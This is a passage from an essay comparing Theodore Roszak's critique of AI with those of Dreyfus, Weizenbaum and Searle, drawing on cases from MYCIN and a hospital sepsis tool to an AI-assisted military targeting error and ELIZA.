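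The record on medicine is more mixed. Roszak described a medical expert system as "a clever compilation of many doctors' experiences" and thought that entrusting patients to one would probably be a disaster. A test published in 1979 by Victor Yu and colleagues had already provided some evidence against him. It evaluated MYCIN, a Stanford program that chose antibiotics. Eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which ones came from the program. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for each of five medical school specialists. A compilation of doctors' experience could evidently do at least as well as a good doctor. But the task was narrow, because human doctors had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts.

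*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a more recent failure that is closer to what Roszak feared. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this is an excellent sign of sepsis, since the doctor has made the diagnosis, but it can't help warn a doctor who hasn't. The company had replaced spotting sepsis early with the easier task of matching past records, and its tests didn't reveal the difference.

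MYCIN's judges could compare its choices with those of other specialists, and hospitals could eventually count the cases that Epic's tool had missed. Some work is much harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

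METR's latest tests support the same conclusion, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the explanation is how developers train them. A computer can automatically check a program or a sum and reward the model for getting it right, but it can't easily do the same for the choice of a research direction.

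These weaknesses may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Until they are gone, an organization can easily make the kind of mistake Roszak warned about by giving a machine the part of a job that is easy to check, seeing excellent results, and forgetting about the rest.

### Decisions about war

Roszak worried most about the use of computers in war. According to Steinberg, the book described how the American military in Vietnam used stored data to classify villages as hostile, and how the computer then marked them for destruction. Steinberg imagined a government one day launching a nuclear first strike and then blaming the computer. He thought the book's chief merit was that it placed the responsibility on the politicians in advance.

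The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has provided a new test of AI's promises. The United States chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI platform from Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends what to strike. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so each target could have been checked for longer than that. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate.

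One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to an old record that the military had not adequately updated after the site changed. The Pentagon had not released its review by late November. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the causes reportedly identified in the review were outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.

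Palantir denies there is any evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company may be right in a narrow sense. If the record was already wrong when it was entered, the software could have worked as intended and still recommended a school as a target. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government attributed the mistake to outdated maps and databases.

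It is also unclear how much anyone delegated. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision to strike the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But that is a weak safeguard if the person has little time and no independent information. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, and so don't get them. Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its message in Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

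The conduct of the whole war fits Roszak's warning more closely than the strike on the school does. Feldstein said that the military was using these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. On Feldstein's account, the leaders, rather than the software, confused the countable task of hitting targets with the open-ended problem of winning a war.

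## How does his case compare with those of Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Searle?

Roszak came late to the argument about AI. Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking the field since the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum published a book against it in 1976, and John Searle published his best-known paper in 1980. Dreyfus thought a digital computer would never have common sense. Searle thought a program would understand nothing even if it seemed to have common sense, and Weizenbaum thought some jobs should stay with people whatever machines could do.

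Weizenbaum called Roszak's book a "thoughtful, sensitive, and sane book," and the University of California Press used his praise to advertise the second edition. John McCarthy linked the two men in *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), his review of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, ten years before he reviewed Roszak. He wrote that Weizenbaum was using computers to illustrate a view of science promoted by Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Roszak. So if either man influenced the other, it may have been Roszak who influenced Weizenbaum. Roszak and Dreyfus reached some of the same conclusions, but their arguments differ so much that there is no need to suppose Roszak borrowed the conclusions from Dreyfus.

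### Dreyfus and the trouble with rules

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, where students told him that computers had made his theories of knowledge obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the Rand Corporation, which hired Hubert to assess Newell and Simon's research. Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001) says Dreyfus concluded that they had solved certain kinds of problem without learning anything about intelligence itself. Rand released his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965 despite Newell and Simon's objections.

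Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions and gave each one a chapter:

- **Biological:** the brain works by processing symbols, as a digital computer does.
- **Psychological:** the mind thinks by manipulating symbols according to formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** formal rules that don't depend on context can capture everything people know.
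- **Ontological:** the world, so far as we can know it, consists of separate elements, each independent of the others.

The epistemological assumption matters most, because if it were true, symbolic AI could succeed even if the psychological assumption were false.

Brey illustrates Dreyfus's argument with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that links "hot" to high temperature and another that links it to spicy food. It needs a third rule for choosing between them, such as "if the text mentions a peppery dish, use the second." But a waiter may warn that the chili is hot because it has just left the oven. So the program needs a rule for exceptions, which will have exceptions of its own. People rarely get stuck like this, and Dreyfus concluded that they don't normally use rules to work out what is relevant.

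Dreyfus thought that people experience things as already meaningful because they have needs and skills. A carpenter at work sees a hammer as something for driving nails, but might see it as a weapon if an intruder came in. Dreyfus thought that seeing things this way depended on having a body. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build "an artificial embodied agent" from parts sufficiently like our own, but he doubted that anyone could do it with a digital computer.

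Brey finds Dreyfus's argument about bodies unclear. People who lose limbs or become paralyzed can still do mathematics, so abstract thinking doesn't seem to require a working body. Dreyfus had a better case if he meant that people need a body to *develop* intelligence, since children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle.

The angriest reply to Dreyfus came from Seymour Papert, who ran MIT's AI laboratory with Marvin Minsky. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of assuming that a problem was unsolvable whenever one method failed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. Finding one name among a million that way can take a million steps. If the names are alphabetized, a program can look at the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the right name,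 and repeat. This takes at most 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. He pointed out that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

These are good objections, and the first also applies to Roszak, who inferred from thirty years of failure that AI was hopeless. But Papert also insisted that the field was not stagnating, and Dreyfus predicted the course of symbolic AI better than he did. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started CYC, a ten-year project to write down common sense in more than a million statements, such as that unsupported objects fall. The result was useful for searching databases, but Brey reports that people no longer expected it to solve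 machine translation, which a program with real common sense should have been able to do.

Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, the program that obeyed commands about toy blocks, also "lost faith" in AI, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus report, and began teaching the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, imagined someone asking whether there is any water in the refrigerator and being told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. Winograd and Flores argued that nobody could fully write out the shared background that makes it the wrong answer. They thought designers should build tools to help people work together instead of trying to make computers intelligent. But a machine might be able to learn the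 shared background even if nobody can write it out.

### Do neural networks escape the objection?

The Dreyfus brothers saw this possibility in 1988. They thought the success of neural networks, which need no hand-written rules, might show that people act intelligently without having a theory of the world. They now worried about generalization, because examples alone don't settle how to treat a new case, as the mushroom program showed. People usually agree about which answer is reasonable, but a network might not give that answer.

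The Dreyfus brothers argued that if a designer builds in limits on how a neural network generalizes, the network has only the designer's intelligence for that one setting. To generalize as people do in new settings, it might have to share our needs, desires and emotions and have a body like ours, including our "vulnerability to injury." They thought neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail."

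Language models are a good test of this, and they mostly count against the Dreyfus brothers. In 2001 Brey could say that no program understood ordinary language well, answered open-ended questions about a text or interpreted the meaning of images, and that neural networks could not handle mathematics or logic. Networks without bodies now do all of these things, and they can usually tell which sense of "hot" a writer means.

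Language models do this without a hierarchy of rules. For each word, a typical model calculates how much weight to give the words before it, then adjusts the list of numbers that represents the word. "Hot" therefore ends up with different numbers after "jalapeño" than after "oven." The model learns to do this in training, without anyone writing a rule about food.

Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not produce common sense, but he seems to have been wrong that a machine needs a body to acquire much of it. His defenders can reply that today's language models learned from text by people who had bodies, and so acquired a human sense of what matters. That is probably true, but it means that a machine can get this sense from people's experience, which Dreyfus did not expect. His defenders also cannot easily say that a neural network is a different kind of machine from the one he criticized,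 since these models run on digital computers.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's argument is much harder to test. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he responded to Roger Schank's programs, which answered questions about simple stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A program of this kind can answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Searle asked whether such a program literally understands the story.

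He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People pass in more Chinese characters, which are questions about a story, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand a word, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. The argument, which Searle later set out formally, goes like this:

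1. A program is defined entirely by its rules for manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Understanding requires the symbols to mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle meant the room to persuade us of step 3. A common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, he said, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

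Searle's answer is weaker than it looks. Nobody could memorize such a program, since it would be vastly larger than any book. If someone could, the process in his head might amount to a second mind that understood Chinese, even though the man did not. His role would be roughly that of a single brain cell in a Chinese speaker, which doesn't understand the language either. The thought experiment doesn't show whether this second mind would exist.

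Searle also considered a program that copied the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied that a man could imitate the brain by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. His argument therefore applies to neural networks too. But some of what researchers have since found inside these networks makes step 3 less obvious. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They could still read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to match the altered board. Searle could say that this is still only symbol manipulation. If so, symbol manipulation can include keeping track of what the symbols stand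 for, at least in a game.

Searle accepted that something not alive might think. He called the brain a machine and allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers might understand, though he never established what those powers were. He also assumed for the sake of argument that a program could perform perfectly, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 are a problem for Roszak but not for him. But because no performance could count against Searle's view, it doesn't help us predict what computers will be able to do.

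### Weizenbaum and the things machines should not do

Weizenbaum's doubts began with his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me," the program found "you" and "me," took the word between them, and put it into a ready-made sentence to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists hoped that programs like this could treat patients.

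In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum separated deciding, which is a matter of calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgment that draws on experience and values. For example, once someone has drawn up a table of points for past convictions and the value of the stolen goods, a program can decide how long to send a burglar to prison. But someone has to choose what goes in the table, and whether to sentence people that way at all. Brey uses a similar case to show a gap in Dreyfus's work. Dreyfus argued that rule-based programs could be competent but never expert, without asking who determines which of the two a job requires. If a legislature replaced a judge's discretion with a list of formal criteria, a competent program would be enough.

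Weizenbaum argued that, since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." This leaves open whether computers should be given such tasks if somebody finds out how. But he also believed that computers should never replace people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love, such as psychotherapy, even if they did it well. McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question itself a "monstrous obscenity."

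McCarthy stood by the question in his review, provided it read "eventually tell," and said that moralizing "both vehement and vague" invites abuse by the authorities. Benjamin Kuipers, then a young AI researcher at MIT, was more sympathetic. He thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against people in AI. His criticism seems fair, because calling a question obscene doesn't answer it. A defendant might prefer a consistent program to a prejudiced judge. Weizenbaum could have said that we owe people we punish a hearing from someone who knows what it is like to suffer, which would hold even if the program gave fairer sentences.

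Roszak's usual objection to computers making decisions about medicine or war was that they could not make them well. That objection gets weaker as computers improve, while Weizenbaum's does not.

### The four cases side by side

| Critic | What machines lack | Kind of limit | Does it reach neural networks? | What would refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roszak | Ideas, with their meaning and the convictions they produce | Principle | Yes, but only if they handle nothing except facts and figures, which is doubtful | A machine that forms and understands ideas; the new proofs are partial evidence |
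| Dreyfus | A body, everyday skills and a sense of what is relevant | Method | The argument about rules does not, but the one about bodies does | A digital computer with common sense and no body; language models come close |
| Weizenbaum | Wisdom and a share in human experience | Morals | Yes, and any other machine | No experiment, only a moral argument that such work need not stay with people |
| Searle | Understanding | Principle, for programs but not for all machines | Yes, if they run as programs | No performance, only an argument that symbol manipulation can produce meaning |

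Roszak's argument is the least developed of the four, mainly because he had no account of how ideas work in the mind. He told Drake that theories are a higher level of organization than facts, but didn't say what happens in someone's head when they have an idea. Dreyfus could point to the step at which a rule-based program would get stuck, but it is hard to know what Roszak would have us look for. If a neural network finds a pattern that nobody had noticed and uses it to prove a theorem, we can't tell from his argument whether it has had an idea.

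In one respect, Roszak chose a better target than Dreyfus did. Dreyfus blamed the rationalist tradition of Plato, Descartes and Leibniz, which held that to understand something is to have a theory of it. Symbolic AI fits that description. Roszak mainly blamed the empiricists for saying that the mind builds ideas out of data, which is much closer to how neural networks learn. But he didn't explain what an idea has that a pattern in data lacks. If he had, his criticism might have applied to today's AI better than Dreyfus's does.

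### What Roszak added

Roszak paid more attention than Dreyfus or Searle to how computers were sold, and to whom. The Kirkus reviewer found his worry about the public condescending. Roszak wrote the book on a word processor and knew that the machine was "only his drudge," but he seemed to fear that nobody else could work this out. The response to ELIZA suggests that he had reason to worry. Weizenbaum's secretary confided in the program even though she had watched him write it, and people who knew computers only from advertisements were probably at least as easily misled.

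Roszak worried most about schools. In the preface to the second edition, he feared a generation "seriously hampered in its capacity to think through" social and ethical questions. He told Drake that small children should learn to read, write and speak critically, and that lessons in using a computer could wait until high school or college. According to Brey, Dreyfus welcomed programs that drilled pupils in spelling or algebra, but feared that more ambitious teaching programs would encourage students to think of their own minds as machines that follow rules.

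The chapter before *Of Ideas and Data* is about Logo, a programming language for children that Papert helped create. A child can make a small "turtle" draw a square by typing commands to go forward 100 steps and turn right 90 degrees, four times over. Papert hoped that such exercises would teach children to think about their own thinking. Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested part of this in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984) by comparing children who had spent a year learning Logo with others who had not. The children who had learned Logo were no better at planning a set of classroom chores. The study was small, and better teaching might have helped, but the result gave schools little reason to rush into teaching Logo.

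Roszak also rejected the claim that children without computer skills would be unemployable, which he called industry propaganda. According to a student's study notes on Roszak, he argued that no statistics supported it and that many "computer literate" people ended up in dull temporary jobs. Statistics soon appeared when the economist Alan Krueger found in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 percent more than similar workers who did not. But in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar wage gap for computer users in Germany, and one almost as large for workers who used a pencil. Presumably pencils did not raise pay, and employers gave both pencils and computers to people who already had better jobs.
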